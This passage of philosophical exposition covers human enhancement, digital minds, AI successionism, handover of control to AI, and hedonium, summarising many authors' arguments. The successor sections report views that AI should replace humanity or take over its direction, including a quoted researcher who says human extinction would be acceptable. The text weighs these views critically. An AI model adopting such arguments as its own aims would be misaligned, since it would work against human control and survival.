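Blackford explains in *Destiny and Desire* (2021) that Agar supports moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to levels within or close to what is now possible for humans. He rejects radical enhancement, which raises them far beyond that. Genetic changes that made someone as good as today's best athletes would be moderate. An intellect that dramatically exceeded Einstein's would be radical, as would a life far longer than that of Jeanne Calment, who died at 122.

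Agar grants that radical enhancement would be useful, for example because brilliant scientists could cure more diseases. But he worries about activities that people value for their own sake. A chess player with a chip as powerful as Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov, could win more prizes, but she would miss the experience of slowly developing her own talent. He also thinks people can imagine themselves giving a great human performance in a way they cannot with a superhuman one. They care about Jane Austen's novels for what the novels reveal about human beings, and a posthuman might find little in them.

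Agar's most vivid example is the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace humans with "pod people". The pod people remember their human lives but feel no love or ambition, and are glad to be free of them. Agar thinks it would be a mistake for a human to become a pod person, and that being glad afterwards would not make it less of a mistake. He does not think it is objectively bad to be one.

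Danaher reconstructs the general argument in Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), supplying the first premise himself.

1. Humans should pursue what promotes or honours their values, and avoid what might fail to do so.
2. Some experiences and ways of living that members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another.
3. Radical enhancement may create beings who do not belong to the human species.
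4. It may therefore create beings whose experiences and ways of living have no value for humans.
5. Humans should therefore not pursue radical enhancement.

The first premise is very cautious, because it rules out anything that *might* fail to promote human values. Agar defends this caution with the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that people should avoid policies with even a small chance of a particularly bad outcome. Danaher replies that Agar needs to specify how bad the outcome must be and how strong the evidence for it must be. Without such limits, the principle could also count against refusing enhancement, since refusing might deprive people of centuries of good health.

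The third premise depends on who counts as human. Agar defines a species by whether its members can and normally do breed with one another, and expects radical enhancement to create barriers to this. Blackford doubts that these barriers would be greater than those that already exist between people of different cultures or classes. Ageless people might mostly marry each other, as Hollywood's rich do, without becoming a separate species. In a 2010 review of *Humanity's End*, Agar's earlier book, Jamie Bronstein adds that the definition may become obsolete if most reproduction takes place in a petri dish. Bronstein suggests instead defining a species as a group that takes part in a common process of social reproduction.

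The line between moderate and radical enhancement is blurred too. Brennan gives the example of someone who can jump ten feet straight up, when the record is 5.4 feet. No unenhanced human could do this, but it hardly seems radical. The distinction can still be useful, since uploading is clearly radical and a slightly better memory is clearly moderate. This vagueness is also a problem for Agar's opponents. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman*, argues that "posthumanity" is an unintelligible concept with no moral force.

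The most damaging criticism of Agar's argument is that it is circular. Being human may explain why people value what they do, but that does not show that they should stay human. Agar seems to need the further premise that remaining human is something humans rightly value, which is close to what he is trying to prove. Blackford doubts that everyone values remaining human, and suggests that people may just as naturally resent their limits.

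In a 2007 letter, printed in *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*, Bostrom argues that fulfilling values people already hold would take them beyond human capacities. Agar had said that everyone values eliminating horrible diseases. Bostrom replies that if people eliminated all lethal diseases, and other causes of death stayed the same, life expectancy would rise to about a thousand years. This reply is strong for health but weaker for intelligence, because someone can consistently want never to get cancer without wanting a mind that finds Austen trivial.

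Davies rescues much of Agar's case by dropping the idea of species. He imagines a young radical who fears growing up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father. She would still be human, but she has reason to prevent the change because it would destroy what matters most to her. This version of the argument resembles Cohen's bias towards keeping valuable things, and it doesn't need a definition of "human" or the premise that humans should remain human. But it no longer applies to everyone, since someone who has always found his emotions a torment might have good reason to join the pod people.

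### The comparison with growing up

Much of Bostrom's reply to these objections relies on a comparison with growing up. As infants become adults, they gain vastly greater powers of thought, lose a few abilities, such as learning a new language without an accent, and come to care about different things. If an adult still counts as the same person as the infant they once were, someone who became posthuman could also remain the same person. If our standard for remaining the same person is so strict that becoming posthuman would violate it, then growing up violates it too, yet we don't think growing up is bad for a child. Bostrom adds that if people normally became posthuman, we would see failing to do so as a misfortune.

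The comparison shows that forgetting one's early life and losing one's old tastes need not be a disaster, which is enough to answer Glannon. It gives less reason for reassurance about what happens to people who are already adults.

Children grow up in an existing community, where adults teach and protect them and they can see roughly what adult life involves. Blackford points out that the first people to undergo radical enhancement would have no role models. He compares them to a young American who sets off for Europe to "find herself", rather than to someone training to be a doctor, who knows fairly well what doctors do. Bostrom assumes that posthumans would have a society suited to them, but somebody would have to become posthuman before that society existed. This difference from childhood would shrink once some people had been enhanced and could describe the results, so it is a better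 reason to wait than to refuse for ever.

Agar also argues that growing up differs from becoming posthuman in whose judgement counts. Parents do not let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, even if the child argues for it well, because the future adult will be better informed and may regret it. Most children also want to grow up. An adult who neither expects nor wants to become posthuman has no such future self to consider, so she can reject an imagined posthuman's judgement of whether her marriage is worthwhile.

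Growing up also ends in a stable state. Agar thinks there is "something a bit tragic about growing up", but that adulthood makes up for it because adults can settle on lasting plans and attachments. He would therefore advise a child against taking a "Peter Pan" pill that kept her a child. Enhancement might never reach a stable state, since each improvement would give people a reason to make another. Davies replies by comparing enhancement to walking along a beach that gets slightly better the further one goes. Anyone who always walks on will never enjoy the beach, but most people can decide that a spot is good enough and sit down. Some might stop at present human adulthood and others much further along, and Davies sees no reason why everyone must stop at the same place.

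Fekete (2026), in *Yes, we can! But should we?*, compares present adults to toddlers. A toddler cannot judge whether raising a family or doing research makes a life worth living. More information would not help much, because the toddler lacks the abilities and experience needed to appreciate it. An adult judging the life of a radically enhanced human may be in the same position.

Fekete does not conclude that the enhanced person should be the final judge of the change. If people could shape their own brain activity precisely, they could also change the standards by which they judged the result. Giving the earlier self a veto would rule out changes that people deliberately seek. But if the later self always decided, almost any change would look like a success, because the change itself may have made her satisfied with it. This weakens the comparison with growing up. Adults' gladness that they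 grew up is not enough to show that the change was good, because the pod people are glad too.

### Children and later generations

Danaher suggested to Agar that parents could avoid the problem of identity by having posthuman children, who would have no human past to lose. Agar accepts that nothing would be wrong with such children's lives, but he thinks people may reasonably prefer human children, because a child who saw her parents as contemptibly primitive could hardly have a worthwhile relationship with them. This reason concerns the relationship more than the child's well-being, and it would matter less if each generation were only slightly more capable than the last.

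Brennan proposes that a society adopt moderate enhancements, let them become normal, and then decide democratically whether to take another step. Brennan thinks it should stop if the only available next step is radical. After enough generations, its members would be radically enhanced by present standards, though nobody would have experienced a radical change. Children would have to receive many of the enhancements before birth or in infancy. Brennan argues that this would not threaten their identity, because it has barely formed by then and people typically remember nothing from before age three.

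This protects identity but gives up Bostrom's condition that people choose each step for themselves. Fekete replies that parents already shape the person who will later judge their choices, and that they might one day owe their children a safe and reliable enhancement, just as they owe them an education. But parents might also make a child unusually obedient or fiercely competitive. The child's later approval would not show that the parents had chosen well, because their choice would have helped produce that approval.

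Brennan's plan would also give people alive today little chance of becoming posthuman. Fekete is less willing to wait, partly because people who rely on ever more capable AI may end up consuming achievements that they can neither produce nor fully appreciate. Enlarging human minds may be the only way to avoid this without limiting the AI. Fekete, chief science officer of a company that develops technology for measuring brain activity, wants enhancement to be available but never compulsory, and admits that competition could put people who refuse it at a disadvantage.

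Agar could accept this kind of argument if the alternative were bad enough. He thinks it can be right to risk death by jumping from a car that is speeding towards a cliff, and that people should have posthuman children if there is no other way to avoid an apocalypse. But the loss Fekete describes is less severe. An unenhanced mathematician could still enjoy working through a proof that a machine had already found, as people enjoy difficult games, and might reasonably prefer this to becoming someone who no longer found the proof difficult.

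## Futures of artificial minds

Fekete wants people to enlarge their minds so that they can keep up with AI. In other visions, minds that run on computers do most of the thinking and perhaps experience all of the happiness. Engineers might copy some of these minds from particular people. They might design others from scratch, and these might live beside humans or replace them.

### Digital people

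Nobody can yet make a digital person by uploading a human mind, but Karnofsky, in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, thinks the technology could be key to moving from an Earth-bound civilisation to a stable one that spans the galaxy. Anyone with the hardware could copy a digital person instantly and exactly, so a hospital short of surgeons could run forty copies of its best one. The world economy has doubled every few decades over the last century. According to the essay's *Final Section*, a machine that duplicated people might make the economy double every year or month until it reached its limits, and digital people might have an even bigger effect.

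Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) works out in detail what might follow if human brains could be emulated on computers. Hanson calls the emulations "ems" and assumes that ordinary competition shapes their world. Employers make many copies of the few hundred most productive humans, and the abundance of willing workers pushes wages down to roughly the cost of the hardware. A typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human and works for most of its waking hours, with breaks in luxurious virtual surroundings that cost almost nothing. Many ems are short-lived copies that work for a few hours and then retire or end. Biological humans no longer have jobs and live on their investments in the em economy.

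Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that economic pressure could lead owners to erase an "obsolete" mind and replace it with the newest edition. Enormous numbers of adult minds could then die young, although they could have lived for centuries.

Ems have human minds, so they can still fall in love and care what their colleagues think of them. But their lives are very different from those in Karnofsky's world of doors, which relies on the same technology. Much of the difference comes from who decides how many copies exist and who owns the computers. A person with a physical body can leave a bad landlord, but a digital person depends on whoever controls the machine she runs on. That controller could pause her, slow her down to save money, or copy her without asking, so to be safe she would need rights that no human has needed before.

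### Minds that gain more from the same resources

Newly designed minds could differ from humans much more than copies of human minds would. Shulman and Bostrom define a "super-beneficiary" as a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. They prefer this term to Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require everyone to give up everything for it. They describe nine ways digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, including rapid copying, cheap upkeep and speed. Computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a humanlike mind on good enough hardware might experience thousands of years in one calendar year.

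Digital minds might also feel better than humans can. Hunger limits how much people enjoy food, and boredom weakens most other pleasures. Shulman and Bostrom suspect that evolution made pain stronger than pleasure because an animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose every chance of reproducing, whereas no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much. A designer of digital minds could make their pleasures as strong as the worst pains.

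Other routes matter more on other theories of well-being. A desire theorist has to consider minds whose wishes are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. An objective list theorist might be impressed by minds that always want to do what is right, sustain more and deeper friendships than a human could, or pursue ever more elaborate projects without tiring. Shulman and Bostrom also doubt that human-sized minds happen to be the most efficient at producing well-being. If well-being grows faster than the resources minds need as they get larger, a few giant minds would produce the most of it, and if it grows more slowly, vast numbers of tiny minds would.

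An example with made-up numbers shows how some of these advantages combine. Suppose a human costs $30,000 a year to support and gets one unit of well-being from each year. A digital mind running at human speed costs $3,000 a year. Its designers have removed most of its pain and boredom, so it gets three units from each year it experiences. Running it ten times as fast takes ten times as much hardware.

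| | One human | Ten digital minds at human speed | One digital mind at ten times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per calendar year | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Years of life experienced | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Well-being per experienced year | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Total well-being | 1 | 30 | 30 |

Cheap upkeep multiplies the result by ten, and the happier design multiplies it by three. If the happier design were impossible, the digital minds would still be ahead by a factor of ten. Speed adds nothing to the total here because it costs proportionally more, but it changes who benefits. A human with ten times the income still experiences only one year of life per calendar year, while a digital mind can spend the extra income on running faster and so experience more. Someone with a person-affecting view might therefore see some reason to speed up an existing mind but no reason to create ten new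 ones.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom blur the difference between a single being that outweighs a human and a group that does so collectively. This difference matters to anyone who compares moral claims one individual at a time. Each of the ten slower minds in the table has a claim three times as strong as the human's, and creating a thousand more such minds would not strengthen any individual mind's claim.

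A being could also have a stronger claim because of what it is rather than how much it gains. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-patient" for a being with higher moral status than a human. Many people reject this possibility because they think humans already have full moral status and nothing could have more. But several familiar theories seem to allow it, as the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel explains in *Superhuman Moral Standing*. For example, if humans matter more than dogs because they can reason about their duties, beings that reason vastly better might matter more than humans.

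### Too few rights or too many votes

Even people who reject utilitarianism would find it hard to share a society with super-beneficiaries. For example, a country of ten million humans could divide $300 billion a year in tax revenue equally, giving each person a basic income of $30,000. If ninety million digital minds then joined with equal rights, the payment would drop to $3,000, which is enough for a digital mind but a tenth of what a human needs. If the country instead gave the money to whoever would gain most from it, humans would get even less. Humans could not change the rules by voting on their own, because digital minds would have 90% of the votes.

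This could happen quickly. If a thousand digital minds doubled in number every month, there would be nearly 17 billion after two years, about twice the present human population.

Forethought describes two opposite mistakes a society could make. One is to give digital beings too few rights by treating them as software that people own. These beings might suffer, or have much worse lives than they could have had. If death is bad in itself, switching them off or heavily altering them could be a wrong on an enormous scale, and owning them might be wrong even if they enjoyed their work. People would have an obvious motive to believe that digital beings are mere tools, and their AI advisers might have been trained to agree.

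The other mistake is to give digital beings full rights, including the vote, and let their faster-growing population take control of society. If human values have special importance, this could destroy almost everything worthwhile. A hedonist might not see it as a mistake if the digital beings were happy.

A society might try to avoid both mistakes by protecting digital minds against suffering and deletion while limiting how many votes they have. Shulman and Bostrom argue that such limits need not be unfair. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would surely restrict reproduction. If people could copy themselves before an election, the law might make them share one vote with their copies. Rules that would be acceptable for humans with these abilities may also be acceptable for digital minds. This argument justifies limiting the votes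 of copies made to win an election better than it justifies limiting the votes of minds that already exist and have their own interests. Rulers have often promised to protect people who could not vote, and many broke that promise.

Another solution is to design digital minds that want to protect humans. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with genetically engineering children to be loyal, which many people would find objectionable. They reply that a child has natural inclinations that engineering might suppress, whereas programmers have to choose some preferences for a new mind and might as well choose good ones. Still, the minds' approval would not show that the arrangement was fair, any more than the approval of a child engineered to be unusually obedient would.

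Surveys suggest that people are currently more likely to give digital minds too little protection than too much. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 Americans. The median researcher gave a 25% chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and a 70% chance by 2100. The public's medians were 30% and 60%. In both groups, more people supported than opposed protecting the welfare of such systems, but support was much weaker than for protecting animals or the environment.

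*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis et al., 2025) reports that 38% of American adults surveyed in 2023 supported legal rights for sentient AI, while 69% supported banning it. Someone could consistently support both, because it might be better not to create such beings but wrong to mistreat them once they exist.

### Successors to humanity

Some people think artificial minds should eventually take humanity's place. The roboticist Hans Moravec called such minds our "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name. In *Robot* (1999), he described future machines as humanity's best hope for the long term, and thought people should help them and then "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

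Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable.

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, so they will reach superintelligence.
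4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI or humans augmented by AI will succeed present humans. He accepts that this could turn out well or badly, but gives two separate reasons to welcome it. Understanding intelligence would fulfil a very old human ambition. It would also, from the point of view of the universe, begin an age of designed intelligent beings, after one in which living things could only copy themselves without understanding how they worked. He thinks people can choose whether to be horrified by AIs or to regard them as "our offspring". In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI* (2026), he recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

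Patel accepts all four steps, but kinship does not reassure him. He points out that the Nazis were human too, and that people would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. He thinks people should give AIs sound values such as honesty, as they try to do with their children, without planning their whole lives. Sutton asks whether there are any universal values to give them.

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella wants to choose the successor more carefully. He thinks the aim of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor". A WIRED report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society quotes him describing it as so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium he organised in New York in September 2025, where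 he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, he asked, why tie "all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes"? Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that it would be fine if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

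Elon Musk's posts show how the mood has changed. In 2014, as Arena's *The Silicon Man* recalls, he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", a post reproduced in Torres (2026), *Would the Singularity Foment War?*

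The philosopher Émile Torres thinks the label "AI successionism" hides how many people expect biological humans to disappear. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026), they argue that many technologists reject replacement by separate AIs but want to become the posthumans who take over. Torres's earlier article *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025) gives the example of the investor Peter Thiel, who hesitated for a long time before telling an interviewer that the human race should survive. He then said he wanted technology to let people change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Torres opposes both outcomes, although someone who gradually became posthuman might keep her memories and her marriage, while a separate AI could inherit the world without continuing any human life.

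### Keeping humans but giving up control

Humanity could also survive and let AI run everything, which critics call "handoverism". In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), Ruxandra Teslo says successionism does not seem common in San Francisco, where she had recently moved, but many people there see handover to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. She takes Alexander, the blogger who reviewed *Deep Utopia*, to favour letting an AI choose humanity's direction once people are satisfied it is fully aligned with human interests. Daily life could then be very pleasant and very human, much as it is for the humans in Banks's Culture. Teslo objects that people would no longer decide where their civilisation was going, and that it is hard to see what democracy would mean.

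Teslo has estimated that 30–40% of people in AI safety support handover, according to Connor Williams (2026) in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*. The estimate is one writer's impression, not a survey result. Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has denied that he or his company supports handover. Williams doubts this, citing Amodei's own writing and more explicit statements by other leaders of the company.

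In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Amodei has consistently opposed handover in public. He thinks most AI companies and their leaders know that people do not want it, but have no better plan. He considers every alternative he knows of worse or unstable, except not building superintelligence. If he is right, people who want humans to remain in charge may have to give up or postpone some of the benefits that made these utopias attractive.

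### Whether the successors would be conscious

Artificial successors to humanity might be brilliant but not conscious. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a society full of economic and technological marvels in which nobody is conscious, and compares it to a Disneyland with no children. Competition could produce such a society even if nobody wanted it, because employers would gradually replace conscious machines with unconscious ones if those did the same work more cheaply.

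The best-known argument that computers could be conscious comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. *Digital people* (Long, 2022) discusses Karnofsky's version of it. Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. She behaves as before throughout and still says she enjoys her coffee. If her experience faded along the way, she would be badly wrong about her own mind without any sign of confusion. It seems more plausible that her experience would continue and she would end up a conscious being with a silicon brain.

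Peter Godfrey-Smith, another philosopher, doubts that the chips could do exactly what neurons do, because that may depend on fine chemical and biological details that silicon cannot reproduce. Even if Chalmers is right, his argument supports consciousness in digital people more strongly than in newly designed minds. The woman was conscious to begin with and her replacement brain works in the same way as the original, but neither has to be true of an AI.

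Supporters of succession can require that AI successors be conscious. Faggella's flame metaphor seems to assume this, and the title of his interview with the astronomer Martin Rees, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, makes it an explicit condition. But it is hard to know when an AI has met this condition, because an AI that has learned from human writing can describe joy convincingly whether or not it feels any.

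Someone who only wanted to maximise expected well-being could prefer digital minds to humans even while doubting that digital minds were conscious. In the earlier example, digital minds produced thirty times as much well-being as a human did, so a one in ten chance that they were conscious would still give them three times the expected well-being. But the same person would have good reason to wait and find out. A delay of some centuries would lose little compared with a future that might last for billions of years, and humans who had already disappeared could not come back to correct a mistake. Some philosophers also think that a being with goals could matter morally without being conscious, and they would be less worried by a future without consciousness.

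### What the successors would value

Conscious successors could still fill the universe with things that humans would find worthless. Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it reliably preserve human values in detail. He compares this to dialling a telephone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the person they wanted. For instance, a mind that shared every human value except the dislike of boredom might find the best experience and repeat it for ever.

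The example is persuasive to anyone who thinks a good life needs variety, but someone who values only pleasure might accept endless repetition. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest for people who think that many things are valuable and that each is essential. If the values of these goods add up, losing one might remove only part of the total value.

Human descendants might also lose some of our values. Sutton remarks that children always develop values that seem strange to their parents and grandparents. But children share most of their biology with their parents and grow up among people, which limits how much values are likely to change in each generation. A designed mind lacks these limits unless its makers provide them.

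In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano looks for a position between trusting all AI successors and rejecting them all. He asks which AIs would be "good successors", meaning AIs that people should be happy to hand the universe to, even if those AIs did not share human goals. He separates this question from whether an AI deserves moral concern. An AI that could suffer would deserve kind treatment, but it might still want to do something pointless with the universe.

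Christiano disagrees with people who expect to be pleased with whatever their AI descendants choose. He thinks they are comparing AIs to children, when comparing them to companies would be just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe pursuing some strange equivalent of profit. He is more hopeful about minds with a history like ours, even if they don't share human values in every detail. Researchers might, for example, simulate evolution until intelligent, social creatures appeared. These creatures would be rather like aliens who had evolved on another planet, and many people would not think everything was lost if such aliens inherited the universe.

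This shows that an AI without human goals could in principle be a good successor, but it gives little reason to hand the future to whatever AI comes first. Today's AIs learn from human writing, so they are not quite like children, companies or evolved aliens. The researcher who found this reassuring may be assuming too much, because a mind can know a lot about human values without sharing them.

### Whether people have agreed to be replaced

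Nobody has asked most people whether they want humanity to have successors. At the New York symposium, a biologist told Vox's reporter that only a select group of people would move on to the next stage of evolution. Teslo wonders what role most people's consent would play in a handover.

Sutton agrees that change should be voluntary, but points out that most people already have little influence over who controls nuclear weapons or governments. That is a problem with the present, and it does not justify making the problem worse. He also warns against feeling entitled to decide how the future goes because "we are here first". This is a stronger point, since no generation asks its ancestors for permission to change things.

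Earlier generations at least made way for human descendants. Succession by artificial minds might be gentler than its critics fear if nobody died early and people gradually stopped having children. But some people would surely want children, and their choice would keep humanity going. If succession were voluntary for everyone, humans would therefore probably go on living beside artificial minds, and removing those humans would require overriding their wishes.

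Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, accept an artificial successor to humanity only in an emergency. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that people should prevent human extinction. If climate change or an incurable virus made extinction likely anyway, they think it might be useful to envisage a successor that could preserve and pass on what humanity valued. On this view, a successor's superior qualities are not a reason to end humanity.

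### Bernard Williams and the charge of prejudice

Even if the successors were conscious and wonderfully good, humans might be entitled to side with one another. Bernard Williams argues for this in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He denies that there is any cosmic point of view from which humans matter more or less than other creatures. People can therefore favour humans because humans matter to them, without thinking that humans are important to the universe. Every human judgement of value, he argues, comes from a human outlook. If Williams is right, Sutton cannot appeal to the point of view of the universe to show that people should welcome their successors.

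Williams imagines that benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens take over the Earth. They know a great deal about humans and conclude that it would be best to remove them. If some people tried to assess the aliens' reasoning impartially, Williams thinks the appropriate question would be "Which side are you on?"

One objection to favoring humans over digital minds is that racists could defend favoring their own race in the same way. In 2015, according to Vox, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people once used claims of special privilege to justify oppressing other human groups and abusing animals.

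Williams replies that racism and speciesism work differently. Racists seldom treat skin colour as a sufficient reason by itself, and usually add false claims about intelligence or character. But most people think that a stranger's being human is reason enough to help them. Peter Singer, the philosopher who did most to popularise the idea of speciesism, objects that a reason isn't good just because most people find it compelling. He argues that people have asked whose side someone is on in many racial, religious and national conflicts, often to silence those who had doubts.

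Singer's reply is strong against humans who want to use their loyalty to deny others a fair share or decent treatment, but weaker against humans who only refuse to disappear. A small nation is not racist for resisting a larger one, even if the invaders would be happier on its land than its own people are. It only needs to claim that its people have as much right to live as anyone else. Williams's aliens threaten humans as the invaders threaten the small nation, so his example supports self-defence better than a general privilege for humans.

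The example also leaves open who is on the human side. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience should have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. A woman whose husband had become a digital person would probably agree. If people instead base their loyalty on shared lives and communities, that loyalty could extend to some AIs too. Shulman and Bostrom observe that people may have closer ties to an AI colleague than to a stranger on the other side of the world.

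*Why I am not a successionist* defends a narrower loyalty, to one's own descendants. It favours a future in which human descendants spread more slowly through space, and have less total well-being, over one in which a supposedly better AI replaces them. It does not object to the way humans evolved from apelike ancestors, but contrasts this with an imagined case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Many readers will feel that the chimpanzees have lost something, however admirable the llamas are. If the problem is that nobody asked the chimpanzees, a succession that every human freely chose would avoid it, but if the problem is that their family line has ended, no successor could be good enough to make up for that.

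## Futures designed for maximum pleasure

Most imagined successors to humanity would still have lives that involve memories, plans and dealing with other minds, but a future designed purely for pleasure might contain no such beings. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), a post on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium, Carl Shulman introduced the word "hedonium" for computing hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy.

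In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes how an AI might produce as much pleasure as possible. The AI would run digital minds in states of euphoria and leave out every mental faculty not needed for pleasure, perhaps including memory, sensory perception and language, so each mind might be little more than a reward circuit. It could save more computing power by simulating brains only roughly, by looking up the results of common calculations instead of repeating them, or by letting many minds share most of their machinery.

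The Sun gives off far more energy than life on Earth uses. Shulman argues that if a civilisation spread through the galaxy and spent even a modest share of its resources on hedonium, the pleasure of all humans and animals would hardly affect the total. Some people call hedonium "utilitronium", though according to EA Forum's *Hedonium* that word can also cover whatever a utilitarian values most, such as satisfied preferences.

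### Three premises

The case for filling the universe with hedonium needs three premises.

1. Only conscious experience has value in itself, and what makes an experience good is how pleasant it is.
2. More pleasure is always better, without limit, whoever or whatever feels it.
3. Pleasure can exist without anything like a human life, and producing it that way takes fewer resources.

If all three are true, friendships and symphonies are worth keeping only where they produce more pleasure than anything else that could be made from the same matter.

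Bentham and Mill accepted the first premise, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism*, hedonism was popular among philosophers only in their era, the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. It still has defenders, and *Precis of The Feeling of Value* argues that we observe the goodness of pleasure directly whenever we feel it. G. E. Moore argued against the premise by imagining two worlds that nobody will ever see, one very beautiful and the other a heap of filth. He thought it better for the beautiful one to exist, and his contemporaries tended to agree. A hedonist about well-being can agree too, since beauty might make a world better without making anyone's life better. The case for hedonium needs the stronger claim that nothing except pleasure makes a world better.

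Hedonists who hold the total view accept the second premise, while people who hold person-affecting views or think value has an upper limit reject it. Supporters of the average view don't care how much hedonium there is, but they could still rank a small world containing only ecstatic minds above any human world.

The third premise depends partly on what pleasure is. If pleasure is a feeling, a very simple system might have it. But the philosopher Fred Feldman thinks pleasure is an attitude, such as being pleased that one's country is not at war, and a mind needs thoughts to be pleased about anything. In a 2003 draft, Roger Crisp held that a pleasure is an experience someone wants, at the time, because of how it feels, but in the published version, *Hedonism reconsidered* (2006), he defended the older idea that enjoyment has a special feeling of its own. Experiments on rats suggest that liking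 food and wanting it are separate processes in the brain, which is some evidence that pleasure could occur without desire. If pleasure does require thoughts or desires, a hedonium mind would have to be more like an ordinary one.

### Pearce's alternative

The philosopher David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom in 1998, also hopes for extraordinary pleasure, but he wants people to keep their varied lives. He wants to abolish suffering and motivate minds with what EA Forum's *David Pearce* quotes him as calling "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss" instead of pain. Feelings would still rise and fall in response to events, but even the lowest would be pleasant.

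Suppose a football supporter's mood now ranges from −5 when her team loses to +5 when it wins. In Pearce's world it might range from +5 to +15. She would still prefer to win and still have a reason to avoid everyday mishaps, such as burning her dinner. Unlike a future made of hedonium, Pearce's would let her keep her team, her friends and her religion, because his proposal changes how good life feels and leaves open what people care about.

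Pearce is a negative utilitarian, meaning he gives reducing suffering priority over everything else. On HedWeb, he argues that this is still a reason to want superhuman bliss, because boredom, disappointment and the faintest regret that life is not better are also forms of suffering, and removing all of them would require a wonderful future. Once nobody suffered, he would see no duty to produce more pleasure.

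Classical utilitarians, who count pleasure and pain equally, would have to go further than Pearce's happy civilisation. Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) discusses their possible obligation to send out self-copying probes that would turn the universe into uniform, blissful matter. The probes would convert Pearce's civilisation too, since its matter could feel more pleasure if arranged differently. Pearce considers it an advantage of his own view, negative utilitarianism, that it does not require this. But negative utilitarianism also has a destructive implication, because painlessly killing everyone would end suffering. Pearce acknowledges that this implication is contested. The two sides can cooperate for a long time, because nobody can make hedonium yet and both want to make existing lives happier.

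They would disagree sooner about risk. Shulman also named the opposite of hedonium, "dolorium", which produces the most pain per unit of energy. He assumes by default that the two would be equally efficient, since designers could set either feeling to its maximum. A civilisation that made three units of hedonium and one of dolorium would then have a net value of two units. If pain mattered five times as much as pleasure, the net value would be minus two.

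Simon Knutsson replies that even if pleasure and pain were equally energy-efficient, hardware for pain might be cheaper or easier to build. A reader of Shulman's post warned that if one powerful group wanted hedonium, its rivals could threaten to make dolorium unless it gave up some of its resources. The same reader doubted that much hedonium would exist in a competitive universe, because matter that only enjoys itself would lose out to matter that reproduces.

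### Why theories of well-being come apart

The three theories of well-being agree about most everyday choices partly because evolution made food, sex, company and success pleasurable. Animals that enjoyed these things left more descendants. A designer of minds could create minds that feel the same pleasure without any of these things.

The clearest example is Moorhouse and MacAskill's "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no real autonomy or growth. Suppose, for illustration, that the same resources could support either a hundred billion people or machines that feel 10,000 times as much pleasure in total. To a hedonist, choosing the people would waste 99.99% of the pleasure the resources could have produced.

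Whether someone who believes in objective goods should prefer the people to the machines depends on how the goods combine. Suppose she thinks each human life contains ten units of value a year, only one of which is pleasure. If she adds everything up, the human future is worth a trillion units a year and the machines are worth a thousand trillion, so she would have to prefer the machines.

She can conclude that the machines lose almost everything only if she holds that no amount of pleasure can make up for the missing goods. Forethought suggests this could be true if the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A future with maximum happiness but no autonomy would then have zero value. Something like this seems true of individual lives, since severe depression can spoil a life in which everything else has gone well. But strict multiplication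 goes too far, because most people would say that a contented baby's pleasure is worth something even though the baby has no autonomy.

### The experience machine

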